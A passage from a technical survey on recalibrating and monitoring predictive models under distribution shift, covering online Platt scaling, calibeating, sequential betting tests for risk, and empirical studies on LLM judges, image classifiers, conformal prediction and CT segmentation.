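on any sequence, for any $B\ge 1$. The unchanged predictor is already included at $B = 1$. The correction's average log loss can then exceed the base predictor's by at most 0.18 after 1,000 patients, 0.024 after 10,000 and 0.003 after 100,000. For scale, forecasting 10% for everyone when 10% are ill has a log loss of 0.33, so the bound is weak at 1,000 patients and useful at 10,000. A hospital can clip more extreme probabilities to the permitted range, but the comparison is then with the clipped predictor.

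A larger $B$ adds better curves to the comparison but also increases the error term. If the share of patients with a disease falls from 50% to 10% under label shift, the Bayes correction is the curve with $a = 1$ and $b = -\ln 9 \approx -2.2$, which requires $B \approx 2.4$. With this $B$, online Platt scaling is guaranteed to have an average log loss within 0.065 of the Bayes correction's after 10,000 patients, without the user having to specify that the share changed.

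Refitting the curve to all past labels at every step has no such guarantee, because its worst-case regret grows in proportion to $T$. In one of Gupta and Ramdas's simulations, the inputs drifted so far that the base predictor's forecasts were the opposite of the truth. The online method then fitted a negative $a$, which reversed the forecasts.

The bound limits how much a correction can increase log loss. It doesn't show that the correction helps; showing that requires a sequential test on the incoming outcomes. It also doesn't guarantee that the probabilities are calibrated, because even the best Platt curve may fit badly.

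### Calibeating

Calibeating, which Foster and Hart named, adds a second correction to the Platt-scaled forecasts. In the simplest version, which Gupta and Ramdas call tracking, the forecaster sorts these forecasts into bins and replaces each one with the past frequency of the outcome in its bin. If 85% of past patients with forecasts between 70% and 80% turned out to be ill, the next patient in that bin gets a forecast of 85%.

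Foster and Hart proved that tracking lowers the mean squared error by roughly the squared calibration error of the original forecasts, minus a term that shrinks like $\ln T/T$. This is a comparative guarantee for any sequence, though only relative to the forecasts being tracked. Gupta and Ramdas bound how much sharpness the binning can lose. With bins of width $\epsilon$, the loss is at most

$$\epsilon+\frac{\epsilon^2}{4}+\frac{\ln T+1}{\epsilon T}.$$

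For 10,000 patients, the best width is about 0.03, and the theorem bounds the loss of sharpness at 0.064. The high and low scorers at the invented source hospital had a sharpness of only 0.09, so a loss within the bound could remove most of it. In the paper's tests on real data, sharpness fell by about 0.005.

Tracking cannot guarantee calibration on every sequence, because no forecaster without randomness can. An adversary who sees each forecast first can make the outcome happen whenever the forecast is 50% or less, and prevent it otherwise. A second version, hedging, avoids this by choosing at random between neighbouring forecasts after the adversary has fixed the outcome. With bin width $\epsilon$, its expected calibration error after $T$ patients is at most $\epsilon/2+2/(\epsilon\sqrt T)$. Even with the best bin width, this bound is 20 percentage points after 10,000 patients and about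 6 after a million. Tracking was still better calibrated than hedging in most of the experiments.

Kuleshov and Ermon (2017), in *Estimating Uncertainty Online Against an Adversary*, had already combined binning and hedging to recalibrate a base predictor's forecasts. In the long run, the recalibrated forecasts are calibrated to within a chosen tolerance, and their average loss exceeds the base predictor's by at most that tolerance. The loss must be bounded and proper. A loss is proper if forecasting the true frequency minimises it on average, as with squared error.

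They also prove that no method can do this for losses that aren't proper. Suppose a third of patients are ill. Without further information, a calibrated forecaster has to predict 1/3 for every patient, which gives an average absolute error of 4/9. Always predicting 0 gives an average absolute error of only 1/3. So if the hospital judges forecasts by absolute error, calibrating them makes them worse, however many labels arrive.

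## Testing a fixed correction after deployment

A hospital can keep its correction fixed and use new outcomes to check whether it predicts better than the base predictor, or whether its risk has exceeded an allowed level. A correction can do better than the base predictor and still exceed the limit, for example if it cuts the error rate from 30% to 15% when the limit is 10%.

Either check may run for months, and ordinary tests don't account for repeated looks at the data. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that a test designed for one sample size will eventually raise a false alarm on a stable model if someone keeps repeating it. With ten equally spaced looks, a two-sided 5% test raises a false alarm about 19% of the time. The tests below limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the hospital checks the data.

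### Multiplying likelihood ratios

Choi's August 2026 test addresses the first question. The hospital fixes the corrected probabilities $p_h(y\mid x)$ before it sees any outcomes. After each outcome, it multiplies a running product by the probability the correction gave to that outcome, divided by the probability the base predictor gave:

$$M_t = \prod_{i=1}^t \frac{p_h(Y_i\mid X_i)}{p_0(Y_i\mid X_i)} .$$

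The product $M_t$ starts at 1, and the hospital confirms the correction as soon as $M_t$ exceeds $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for a 5% false-confirmation rate. The logarithm of $M_t$ is the base predictor's total log loss minus the correction's, so at this rate the correction's total log loss must be lower by more than $\ln 20 \approx 3$.

The null hypothesis is that the base predictor's probabilities are exactly right, given each patient's record and everything observed earlier. The mix of patients may change in any way. The error bound is Ville's inequality, which also justified the imaginary gambler's bets on weighted losses:

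1. Under the null hypothesis, the expected value of the next factor is $\sum_y p_0(y\mid x)\,\frac{p_h(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)} = \sum_y p_h(y\mid x) = 1$. On average, the next patient therefore leaves the product unchanged, whatever happened before.
2. Suppose the hospital freezes the product once it exceeds $1/\alpha$. Its expected value after $T$ patients is still 1.
3. The frozen product is never negative, and it exceeds $1/\alpha$ whenever a crossing has occurred. Its expected value is therefore at least $\frac1\alpha\Pr(\text{crossing by } T)$, so this probability is at most $\alpha$.
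4. The bound is the same for every $T$, so it also holds for monitoring without an end date.

For example, suppose the base predictor gives every patient a 20% chance of disease and the correction gives 40%. Each diseased patient multiplies the product by 2, and each healthy one multiplies it by 0.75. If 20% is right, the average factor is $0.2\times2+0.8\times0.75=1$. If the first six patients are all diseased except the third, the product goes 2, 4, 3, 6, 12, 24, and the hospital stops. That would be a lucky run, because even if 40% is right, the product's logarithm grows by only about 0.105 per patient on average, so confirmation takes roughly $3/0.105\approx29$ patients.

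Confirming the Bayes correction at the label-shift hospital would take about 24 labelled patients. The covariate-shift hospital has identical unlabelled records, but its base predictor is right, so the chance of ever confirming the correction there is at most 5%. A few dozen labels are therefore often enough to determine whether the correction helps, which is impossible with any number of unlabelled records alone.

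In Choi's simulations, the shift moved outcomes by about 0.56 standard deviations on average. The test confirmed the right correction in all 5,000 runs, after a median of 16 outcomes. Without a shift, it confirmed that correction within 200 outcomes in 3.4% of runs. This rate is below 5% because the product usually jumps well past 20 when it crosses 20.

The hospital can also reject the correction at a second boundary, 1/20. If the corrected probabilities are exactly right, the chance of wrongly rejecting them is at most 5%. Between the two boundaries, the test is inconclusive.

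If the hospital is unsure how large the correction should be, it can average the products of several candidates, with weights fixed in advance. An average over five candidates took a median of 19 outcomes to cross 20, instead of 16. An average above 20 is evidence for the candidates as a group, and the 5% bound doesn't cover picking out the most successful one. A correction that is updated as outcomes arrive can also provide valid evidence against the base predictor, but doesn't confirm any single version.

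### What confirmation leaves open

The 5% bound applies when the base predictor is exactly right. It can fail when the base predictor is slightly wrong but still better than the correction, so confirmation does not guarantee that the correction improves on the base predictor. If 25% of patients in the example are diseased, the base predictor's 20% has a lower average log loss than the correction's 40%, but the chance of eventually confirming the correction is between 20% and 27%. In one of Choi's simulations, the correction was twice the right size and had no average advantage over leaving the predictions alone, but it was confirmed within 200 outcomes in 82% of runs.

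It also doesn't identify the cause of the shift. If a stricter definition of disease lowered the rates among high and low scorers to 50% and 6%, the evidence for the Bayes correction would be the same as if the disease had become rarer. Choi found that a correction for increased variance was confirmed in 97% of runs when only the mean had changed.

Confirmation also does not bound future error, because the product measures an advantage on past patients and future patients may differ. A confirmed correction may still be far from the right size, since an offset half that size was confirmed in every run.

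### Confidence sequences for deployed risk

For the second question, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, compare the risk in use with the risk at the source. Let $R_k$ be the risk at step $k$ and $\bar R_t$ the average of $R_1,\dots,R_t$. The null hypothesis is

$$\bar R_t \le R_P + \epsilon \quad\text{for every } t,$$

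where $R_P$ is the source risk and $\epsilon$ is a tolerated increase.

A confidence sequence gives a lower bound $L_t$ on $\bar R_t$ after every step, and these bounds all hold at once with probability at least $1-\delta_T$. The calibration set gives an upper bound $U$ on the source risk, and this bound fails with probability at most $\delta_S$. The monitor raises an alarm when $L_t > U+\epsilon$. A false alarm requires one of the bounds to fail, so its probability is at most $\delta_S+\delta_T$. To test the risk against a fixed limit such as 10%, the hospital can replace $U+\epsilon$ with that limit and needs no source data.

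The method needs a bounded loss and independent cases with true labels, but it allows their distribution to change at every step. The hospital can label a random sample of its patients, but labelling only the cases that worry doctors would make the risk look too high.

Averaging over the whole history delays detection. Suppose the error rate is 10% for 1,000 patients and then jumps to 30%, with an alarm level of 15%. The running risk doesn't pass 15% until 334 more patients have arrived, and the confidence bound takes even longer to pass it.

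### Betting on the current risk

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test a stricter hypothesis, that the expected loss is at most $\epsilon$ at every step, given the past. Here $\epsilon$ is the risk limit itself. For losses $z_i$ between 0 and 1, the product is

$$M_t = \prod_{i=1}^t \big(1+\lambda_i(z_i-\epsilon)\big),\qquad 0\le\lambda_i<1/\epsilon,$$

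and the alarm sounds when it reaches $1/\delta$. The bet $\lambda_i$ may depend only on earlier losses. Under the null hypothesis, each factor has an expected value of at most 1, so Ville's inequality limits the chance of a false alarm to $\delta$. The cases needn't be independent, and the shift may take any form. The test uses the true label of every monitored case.

The table shows roughly how many labelled cases the test needs to detect a violation of a 10% limit with $\delta=0.1$, if the violation starts immediately and the bet is the best one for the true error rate.

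| True error rate | Labelled cases before an alarm |
|---|---|
| 12% | 1,100 |
| 15% | 190 |
| 20% | 52 |
| 30% | 15 |

A period of low error can delay detection here as well. With the best bet for a 20% error rate, 100 cases at a 5% error rate shrink the product so much that detecting a later rise to 20% takes about 174 extra cases. Timans and colleagues give a worst-case delay that grows with the time before the shift. In practice, they bet nothing while the average past loss is below the limit, and they use a window of recent cases to react faster, though they warn that a short window can increase false alarms.

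The experiments covered outlier detection, satellite images from later years than the training data, and a ship's turbine whose compressor gradually wore out. The risk limit and the false-alarm probability were both set to 10%. The betting test had the shortest delays of the methods that control false alarms. Comparing the observed running risk directly with the limit was faster but raised too many false alarms.

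An alarm is strong evidence that the risk exceeded its limit at some point, perhaps only briefly, but the absence of an alarm doesn't establish that the risk is acceptable. Timans and colleagues monitor many candidate thresholds in parallel and drop each one that triggers an alarm. Their guarantee holds for each threshold separately, but not for a rule that keeps switching to one of the remaining thresholds.

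For the first question, betting can also test a better null hypothesis, that the correction's expected squared error is no lower than the base predictor's for any patient, given the past. In the 20% versus 40% example, the correction's squared error is 0.28 lower for a diseased patient and 0.12 higher for a healthy one. With a bet of 1.19 on this difference, each diseased patient multiplies the product by 4/3 and each healthy one by 6/7. If 25% of patients are diseased, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is now at most 5%. If 40% are diseased, confirmation takes about 133 patients instead of 29. The extra labels seem worth collecting when the base predictor is unlikely to be exactly right.

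Other monitors test calibration. Farran tracks the percentile at which each outcome falls in its forecast distribution and tests whether the pattern of these percentiles changes. On a standard benchmark, the method's detection rates were competitive with the best alternatives, but it took much longer to detect local drift. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) tests whether differences in predicted log-odds between borrowers still match differences in default risk. It conditions on each month's number of defaults, so it does not detect changes that add the same constant to everyone's log-odds, as a label shift does.

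### A few true labels and many model-made ones

True labels are often expensive. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, keep the null hypothesis about running risk but estimate that risk with the help of a second model, which labels cases automatically. With $n$ truly labelled cases and $N$ others at a given step, the estimate is

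$$\hat R = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ell\big(f(\tilde x_j),\tilde y_j\big) + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)-\eta\,\ell\big(f(x_i),\tilde y_i\big)\Big],$$

where $\tilde y$ is a model-made label and $\eta$ is the weight on such labels. Suppose $\eta=1$ and the model-made labels indicate a 12% error rate on the unlabelled cases. On the truly labelled cases they indicate 13%, but the real figure is 15%. The estimate is $12+15-13=14\%$.

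The two terms containing $\eta$ cancel on average, so the estimate is unbiased however bad the labelling model is. This requires both groups of cases to come from the same distribution at each step, and $\eta$ to depend only on earlier data. The alarm rule and the false-alarm bound of $\delta_S+\delta_T$ are the same as before. The method needs at least one true label per step.

A good labelling model reduces the noise in the estimate, but it also lets the estimate range from $-\eta$ to $1+\eta$, which widens the confidence bounds. The paper gives an approximate formula for the delay before an alarm. Suppose the true error rate is 30% from the start, the alarm level is 20%, $\delta_T=0.2$, and each step has one true label and 15 unlabelled cases. With true labels alone, the alarm takes about 88 steps (with the formula's free parameter at its best value). If the labelling model also finds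 a 30% error rate, and its losses have a correlation of 0.9 with the true losses, giving its labels full weight reduces the delay to 74 steps. If the correlation is 0.7, full weight increases the delay to 104 steps, while a weight of 0.66 reduces it to 82. Zhang and colleagues choose the weight from recent data.

The tests used one true label and 15 unlabelled cases per step. On increasingly noisy photographs, the risk passed its limit at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the version that used only true labels did so at about step 800. A method without target labels never raised an alarm. For a language model answering questions, the risk passed its limit at step 280, and the new method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for the version that used only true labels. The new method's alarms came usefully earlier, by about 40 steps in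 the first test and 30 in the second, but most of the delay remained.

### Models that change while in use

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, monitor models that keep adjusting their weights to unlabelled inputs. Their null hypothesis is that the average risk of the successive models, each measured at the step when it was in use, does not exceed the original model's source risk by more than a tolerance. With true labels, a confidence sequence can test this as before. Although these models are not corrected post hoc, the same kind of null hypothesis works for corrections that are updated while in use.

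Without target labels, Schirmer and colleagues use the model's uncertainty, which is one minus its highest class probability. They count the cases where this exceeds a cutoff. For classification errors, the simplest form of their lower bound is

$$\text{average error rate} \ge \text{average share uncertain} - \Pr\nolimits_P(\text{uncertain but right}).$$

If 30% of target cases are uncertain and 4% of source cases are uncertain but right, the target error rate is at least 26%. This assumes that the share of cases that are uncertain but right rises from source to target by no more than the share of target cases that are confident but wrong. The assumption can fail and cause false alarms if the model becomes uncertain about cases it still gets right. If the model becomes confidently wrong, the bound still holds but may be too low to trigger an alarm.

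To limit these problems, they use the original labelled calibration set to reset the uncertainty cutoff for each new version of the model. They report reliable detection without false alarms across several datasets and adaptation methods. This is the method that never raised an alarm in Zhang and colleagues' photograph test.

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, found that a monitor can raise false alarms when it uses the same errors as a running correction. Their correction adjusts the slope and offset of a frozen model's forecasts for the next 96 time steps, while the monitor tests whether the forecast-error scores are exchangeable. Consecutive forecasts share 95 of their 96 outcomes, so the scores are dependent even if the forecasts are as good as possible. In a simulation without any shift, the monitor raised false alarms in 58 or 59 of 60 runs when outcomes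 were reused, compared with 2 or 3 when they were not. Using only every 96th forecast restored the guarantee for a fixed scoring rule, but not for one that keeps learning.

The running correction also hid lasting changes from its own monitor because it adjusted to them within 96 steps, while the frozen model's errors stayed high. A hospital that uses a running correction should therefore monitor the base predictor's errors too.

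### Predictions served before an alarm

All these tests need evidence from cases that have already received predictions. In Zhang and colleagues' language-model test, the faster method raised an alarm 220 steps after the risk passed its limit, or about 3,500 answers at 16 cases per step.

The alarm takes longer when outcomes arrive late. Suppose a hospital sees 50 patients a day, learns each outcome after 30 days, and has an error rate that jumps from 10% to 20%. The betting test needs about 52 outcomes to raise an alarm, so even under the table's favourable assumptions, the hospital sees about 1,550 patients first, with about 155 more errors than at a 10% rate. If it labels only one patient in twenty, the alarm takes about 51 days and the extra errors rise to about 255.

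An alarm can prompt the hospital to recheck these patients, but it can't undo a treatment that a wrong prediction has already led to. To protect patients from this, the hospital would have to use a more cautious rule before it has evidence of a shift, which would mean longer lists or more referrals.

The response to an alarm also needs testing. In Han and colleagues' experiments, some automatic responses acted too often on clean data, and some made the forecasts diverge.

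## How corrections have performed on shifted data

In many of the experiments described so far, researchers created the shift by resampling data or adding noise. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 instead tested corrections in a different setting from the one where they were fitted. When a correction fails such a test, either an assumption was wrong or the test set was too small to tell whether the correction works.

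### Language models as judges

One language model can grade another's answers by giving the probability that each is right. In a paper published in September 2026, Afrin and Shihab audited whether corrections to these probabilities still work when they are fitted on one kind of task and applied to another. They used eight tasks with 40 questions each, including arithmetic problems, reading comprehension, summaries and programming.

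Each judge received a question, a reference answer and the answer to grade, and had to reply with one number between 0 and 1. Replies without a number counted as 0.5, and one judge left out the number in 21% of its replies. Afrin and Shihab split each task's questions into groups of 24 and 16. For each transfer, they fitted corrections to the source task's 24 questions and tested them on the target task's 24, keeping the target's other 16 as a small local sample. Eight judges and 56 ordered pairs of tasks gave 448 primary transfers. Five more judges, and a second model to write the answers, brought the total to 1,176.

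The table covers the primary transfers. Temperature scaling is Platt scaling without the added constant, so it only divides every score's log-odds by the same fitted number. The label-shift correction is the iterative maximum-likelihood method described earlier, applied after Platt scaling.

| Correction | Labels used | Mean squared error | Transfers made worse (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0.414 | – |
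| Platt scaling | 24 source | 0.362 | 34% (18–48%) |
| Platt scaling with estimated weights | 24 source | 0.362 | 34% (18–49%) |
| Label-shift correction | 24 source | 0.437 | 49% (33–64%) |
| Temperature scaling | 24 source | 0.267 | 13% (2–26%) |
| Platt scaling | 16 target | 0.278 | 12% (0–31%) |
| Temperature scaling | 16 target | 0.243 | 9% (0–24%) |

Giving every answer a 50% chance of being right yields a mean squared error of 0.25. The uncorrected judges did far worse, and only temperature scaling on target labels did better, by a small margin. Much of its gain probably comes from pulling extreme scores towards 50%.

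Platt scaling can give inaccurate probabilities on a target task because its added constant reflects how often answers are right on the source task. In a fifth of the source fits, the multiplier was almost zero, so every answer got roughly the same probability. If 10% of answers are right on the source task and 80% on the target task, a constant forecast of 10% has a mean squared error of 0.65 on the target task.

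Using target labels cut the share of harmful transfers from 34% to 12% for Platt scaling, but only from 13% to 9% for temperature scaling. The choice between the two methods therefore mattered about as much as where the labels came from.

With 24 test answers per transfer, some of the apparent harm is chance. If a correction lowers the expected squared error by 0.05, and the change for a single answer has a standard deviation of 0.3, the correction will look harmful in about 21% of tests of this size. The averages are more reliable. In each of ten random splits of the questions, Platt scaling lowered the average error, by between 0.019 and 0.060, and temperature scaling on target labels did harm in at most 16% of transfers.

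Twelve of the thirteen judges were small, with between about 1 and 9 billion parameters. The only frontier model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, with 56 transfers. Platt scaling fitted to source data did more harm to the better judges' probabilities. It raised the average error from 0.299 to 0.317 for the four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and from 0.232 to 0.284 for Claude. Platt scaling fitted to 16 target labels lowered both errors to about 0.18. A bad correction can do more damage when the original probabilities are good, so the primary results may understate the risk for strong models, though one frontier judge is weak evidence.

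### Why the weights changed nothing

Afrin and Shihab found that weighting by the likelihood ratio, which should correct a covariate shift, did not change the average error of Platt scaling. They estimated the weights with a classifier trained to distinguish source questions from target questions by their wording. It usually separated the two sets perfectly, so they had no measurable overlap. After capping and rescaling, the weights were nearly equal, with a median effective sample size of 23.9 out of 24. A value this high normally suggests a mild shift, but here the weights were nearly equal because every source question was about equally unlike the target.

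A test of the method itself used artificial shifts built from the judges' real scores, with 200 source examples in each run. The table gives the mean squared error on the target.

| Artificial shift | Platt scaling | Estimated correction | Correction with known ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift, strong | 0.324 | 0.256 | 0.257 |
| Covariate shift, mild | 0.232 | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Label shift | 0.233 | 0.214 | 0.173 |
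| Conditional shift | 0.314 | 0.313 | 0.314 |

Under the strong covariate shift, answers with low scores were right 75% of the time and answers with high scores 25% of the time. The version of the Platt curve tested could not slope downwards, so it could not fit both groups, and weighting made it fit better at the scores common in the target data. Under the mild shift, the curve already fitted well at all scores, so weighting did not improve it.

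The weighting code therefore works when source and target overlap. On the real tasks the overlap assumption failed, at least when questions were represented by their words. There might be some overlap under another representation. The relationship between scores and correctness may also have changed.

Afrin and Shihab also conclude that the real shifts were not label shifts, because the label-shift correction helped in the artificial case and did harm in the real ones. This conclusion is less certain because the artificial test had 200 source labels and the real transfers had 24, so a poorly fitted Platt curve could have caused some of the harm.

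### Lower squared error and worse decisions

Afrin and Shihab also tested a rule that accepts an answer if its probability is at least 50% and otherwise defers it, with a loss of 0.5. Platt scaling fitted on the other seven tasks raised the expected loss from 0.507 to 0.728 and reduced the share of answers accepted from 74% to 37%.

An invented example shows how squared error and cost can move in opposite directions. Suppose accepting a wrong answer costs 1, and answers with a raw score of 99% are right 60% of the time. Their mean squared error is 0.39. A correction that lowers the score to 40% reduces the error to 0.28, but the system now defers these answers at a cost of 0.5 each, when accepting them would have cost 0.4 on average. (The study's own figures seem to imply a charge above 1 for a wrong acceptance.)

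An increasing correction also keeps the answers in the same order, so a system that accepts the top half of its answers would accept the same ones with or without the correction.

### A certificate that a correction has failed

The accuracy gap, the difference in the share of right answers between the two tasks, was a weak warning sign. Its correlation with the change in squared error under Platt scaling was 0.25, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.55, and it fell to 0.09 with the second answer-writing model.

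Afrin and Shihab turn the gap into a formal test. Let $\pi$ be the share of right answers and $\mu$ the average corrected probability, with subscripts $s$ for source and $t$ for target. The calibration error at the target is at least $|\pi_t-\mu_t|$, because errors in individual probabilities can cancel in the average but can't add to it. The triangle inequality then gives

$$\mathrm{CE}_t \ge |\pi_t-\pi_s| - |\mu_t-\mu_s| - |\pi_s-\mu_s| .$$

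The certificate replaces these quantities with averages over $n$ labelled examples from each task and subtracts $6\epsilon$, where

$$\epsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4(K+1)/\delta)}{2n}}$$

and $K$ is the number of candidate corrections. The resulting bound holds for all $K$ at once with probability at least $1-\delta$. If it exceeds the tolerated calibration error, the user can reject the correction. A result below the tolerance is no evidence that the correction works, so the certificate can never approve one.

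With $K=6$, $\delta=0.05$ and 16 examples per task, the margin $6\epsilon$ is 2.67. The accuracy gap can't exceed 1, so none of the 2,688 audits on real data could reject. With 1,024 examples, the margin is 0.33. The bound was always valid in simulated populations with known calibration errors, but with a tolerance of 0.10 it detected only 13% of failures at 1,024 labels and 2% at 512.

The certificate is also looser than necessary. Suppose that 80% of answers are right on the source task, where the corrected probabilities average 80%, and 40% are right on the target task, where they average 75%. The formula gives 0.35, and subtracting the margin at 1,024 examples leaves 0.02. Comparing accuracy with average corrected probability on the target task also gives 0.35 and needs no source data. Its margin is only $2\epsilon = 0.11$, which leaves 0.24, enough to reject.

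Some target labels are necessary because two targets with identical unlabelled data can need different corrections. When only 16 labels were available, using them to fit temperature scaling was clearly better than using them to run the certificate.

### Recalibrated image classifiers

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, fitted four recalibration methods to six image classifiers, using a tenth of the ImageNet validation images. They tested the recalibrated classifiers on the remaining images and on 95 corrupted versions (19 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity). Their main measure was the average gap between confidence and accuracy over 15 bins.

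On clean images, temperature scaling reduced this gap from 0.094 to 0.016 for the model ConvNeXt. For another model, EVA, it increased the gap by 0.018 at corruption level 4 and by 0.034 at level 5. The other three methods also made EVA worse at these levels.

The newer models were underconfident on clean images, so recalibration raised their confidence. Corruption lowers accuracy more than confidence, which counteracts the original underconfidence. Suppose a model has 75% confidence and 85% accuracy on clean images, and a temperature correction closes the gap. On corrupted images, the model has 65% confidence before correction and 60% accuracy. The same correction raises its confidence to about 73%, widening the gap from 5 points to 13. Older models such as ResNet tended to be overconfident even on clean images, and correcting them by lowering confidence still helped under shift.

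A blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so the corruption is arguably a covariate shift in the images. But the correction uses only the score, and how often answers with a given score are right has changed. Weighting the calibration images couldn't have fixed this, because none of them were artificially corrupted. The harm is unlikely to be due to chance, since each corruption was tested on about 45,000 images.

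Artificial corruption may exaggerate the problem. On ImageNet-V2, which contains newly collected photographs, recalibration still improved ConvNeXt but made EVA worse. On ImageNet-A, which contains natural photographs chosen because they fool ResNet, it made ConvNeXt worse too.

In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks whose shifts came from changes such as a new scanner, hospital or location. For single models, adding unrelated pictures of textures to the calibration set, about one for every ten original images, gave the best calibration under shift. Presumably the textures make the corrected predictions less confident on unfamiliar images. Adding them often worsened calibration on unshifted data, and for averages of several models it often worsened calibration under shift too.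 When every method used the textures, those designed for shift did no better than simple ones.

### Prediction sets during the pandemic

In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) studied eight tasks that predict details of business transactions. Lee trained the models on records from before February 2020, calibrated prediction sets for 90% coverage on the first half of the records from February to July 2020, checked them on the second half, and tested them on later records. The table gives averages over 50 training runs. The last column gives results for the same procedure with data from 2018 and 2019.

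| Predicted detail | Coverage, second half of February–July | Coverage after July | Drop in the 2019 comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 90.8% | 13.7% | 0.0 points |
| Shipping conditions | 93.5% | 21.8% | 0.5 |
| Sales group | 83.6% | 12.4% | 2.0 |
| Shipping point | 91.2% | 72.7% | 1.5 |
| Delivery terms, by item | 95.0% | 83.7% | 0.6 |
| Plant | 92.0% | 81.4% | 1.8 |
| Delivery terms, by order | 95.5% | 87.0% | 1.2 |
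| Sales office | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1 |

Each calibration set had at least 35,737 records. For independent records, the Beta distribution described earlier has a standard deviation of 0.16 points at that size, so the large drops came from a failure of exchangeability rather than an unlucky calibration set. Coverage also varied widely between training runs. For the shipping point, average coverage after July was 72.7%, but the median was 89.9%, because a minority of runs failed badly.

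The pandemic may not be the whole cause. Models for shipping conditions and sales groups relied heavily on the document number, and only 2% of those numbers appeared in both the training and test data. But new transactions get new numbers in any year, and the 2019 comparison shows little drop in performance.

For shipping conditions, accuracy rose by 11.9 points while coverage fell by 71.6, so monitoring accuracy would have been misleading. Lee attributes the drop in coverage to confident mistakes, but the score may also have contributed. It adds up the class probabilities from the most likely class down to the true one, so a correct prediction made with 98% confidence scores 0.98. If the threshold was set using less confident predictions, even this correct class can fall outside the set.

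Standard tests for shift detected a change in all eight tasks, but the size of the change barely predicted the loss of coverage. The share of the model's feature importance held by its most important input was a better predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.83 across these tasks. The correlation was much weaker for random forests and neural networks. Lee chose the suggested 40% warning level for this share using the same eight tasks.

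Adaptive conformal inference raised coverage by 48 to 72 percentage points on the three worst tasks. On the sales group task, however, it did so by including 74% to 89% of the 459 possible groups in its prediction sets.

### Outlining organs at another site

In *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation*, Adhikary, Chabi and Mastmeyer (2026) tested a high-probability guarantee on a network that gives each voxel (a small cube of a CT scan) a probability of belonging to an organ. A threshold determines which voxels to mark. For each of 12 organs, they chose a threshold meant to keep the average share of missed voxels at or below 10% for at least 90% of calibration sets.

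One study calibrated its thresholds on 236 scans from the AMOS collection. A control test on repeated splits of these scans succeeded, with every organ within the limit in at least 95% of splits. The study then applied the same thresholds, without recalibrating, to 163 scans from another collection, RAOS, which includes many patients who have had organs removed.

Seven organs exceeded the 10% limit on the share of missed voxels. For the duodenum, that share rose from 6.3% to 29.7% (interval 26.4% to 33.0%). Six of the seven had intervals entirely above 10%. The exception was the spleen, at 10.5% (interval 9.8% to 11.2%), which may meet the limit. The bladder was within the limit at 8.8%, but its interval reached 10.5%. Both adrenal glands passed only because their threshold was zero, which marks every voxel in the scan.

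The exchangeability assumption failed, but the cause is unclear. The average miss rate was nearly the same for patients with and without prior surgery, and neither sex nor the use of contrast dye explained much. Information about scanners and protocols was missing. The calibration predictions also came from different versions of the network than the one used on RAOS, which the theorem doesn't allow. Using a single version on the RAOS scans didn't change the verdict for any organ, so this mismatch probably isn't the cause.

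With only 59 calibration scans, the typical number of organs over the limit fell from seven to two. The smaller sample requires a larger margin for sampling error, which lowers the thresholds, so more voxels are marked. The larger margin happened to offset some of the effect of the shift, but also produced many more false positives.

Local labels restored useful control for six organs. When at least half of the marked voxels had to belong to the organ, Adhikary and colleagues needed 25 RAOS scans with a bound based on betting and 30 to 40 with an older bound. Conformal risk control needed 10 to 15 scans, but its guarantee is weaker because it holds only on average. With 25 scans, it left up to 17.4% of individual cases above the 10% limit, compared with at most 1% for the betting bound. For the duodenum, gallbladder and adrenal glands, even 100 scans were not enough to meet the requirement.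 The calibration and test scans came from the same site, so a hospital with more varied patients might need more scans.

### Telling a broken assumption from bad luck

A small test set adds noise to the variation between calibration sets. Angelopoulos and Bates combine the two in what statisticians call a beta-binomial distribution. For split conformal prediction with $n$ calibration examples, $m$ test examples and an expected coverage of $c$, the variance of the measured coverage is

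$$c(1-c)\,\frac{n+m+1}{m(n+2)},$$

if all examples are independent draws from one distribution and no scores tie. At a 90% target this gives:

| Calibration examples | Test examples | Standard deviation of measured coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 6.7 points |
| 100 | 1,000 | 3.1 points |
| 1,000 | 25 | 6.1 points |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.3 points |

A hospital that measures 80% coverage on 25 patients has little reason to suspect a shift, but the same coverage on 1,000 patients is strong evidence of one. When the test set is small, more calibration data barely helps to detect a shift. The pottery test also left it unclear whether the data had shifted.

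Other results are too far from their target to be explained by chance at almost any sample size. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that coverage for kidney-disease predictions, with a target of 90%, fell from 97% to between 22% and 25% when the models moved from a public dataset to hospital records. Even with only 100 calibration patients and 25 test patients, coverage that low would be more than nine standard deviations below the target.

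Comparisons between corrections need more data still, because the differences are small. You, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, predicted deaths in intensive care from 106,488 records at 82 hospitals. They set separate thresholds for patients with and without a particular measurement on record, and measured how far coverage was from 90% in the worse group. For one model, separate thresholds reduced this gap by 0.34 points when the test hospitals were pooled, but increased it by 0.23 points on average within single hospitals. The intervals for both changes include zero, so the reversal could be due to chance. It could also be real, because pooling gives hospitals different weights and lets low coverage at one hospital cancel high coverage at another.

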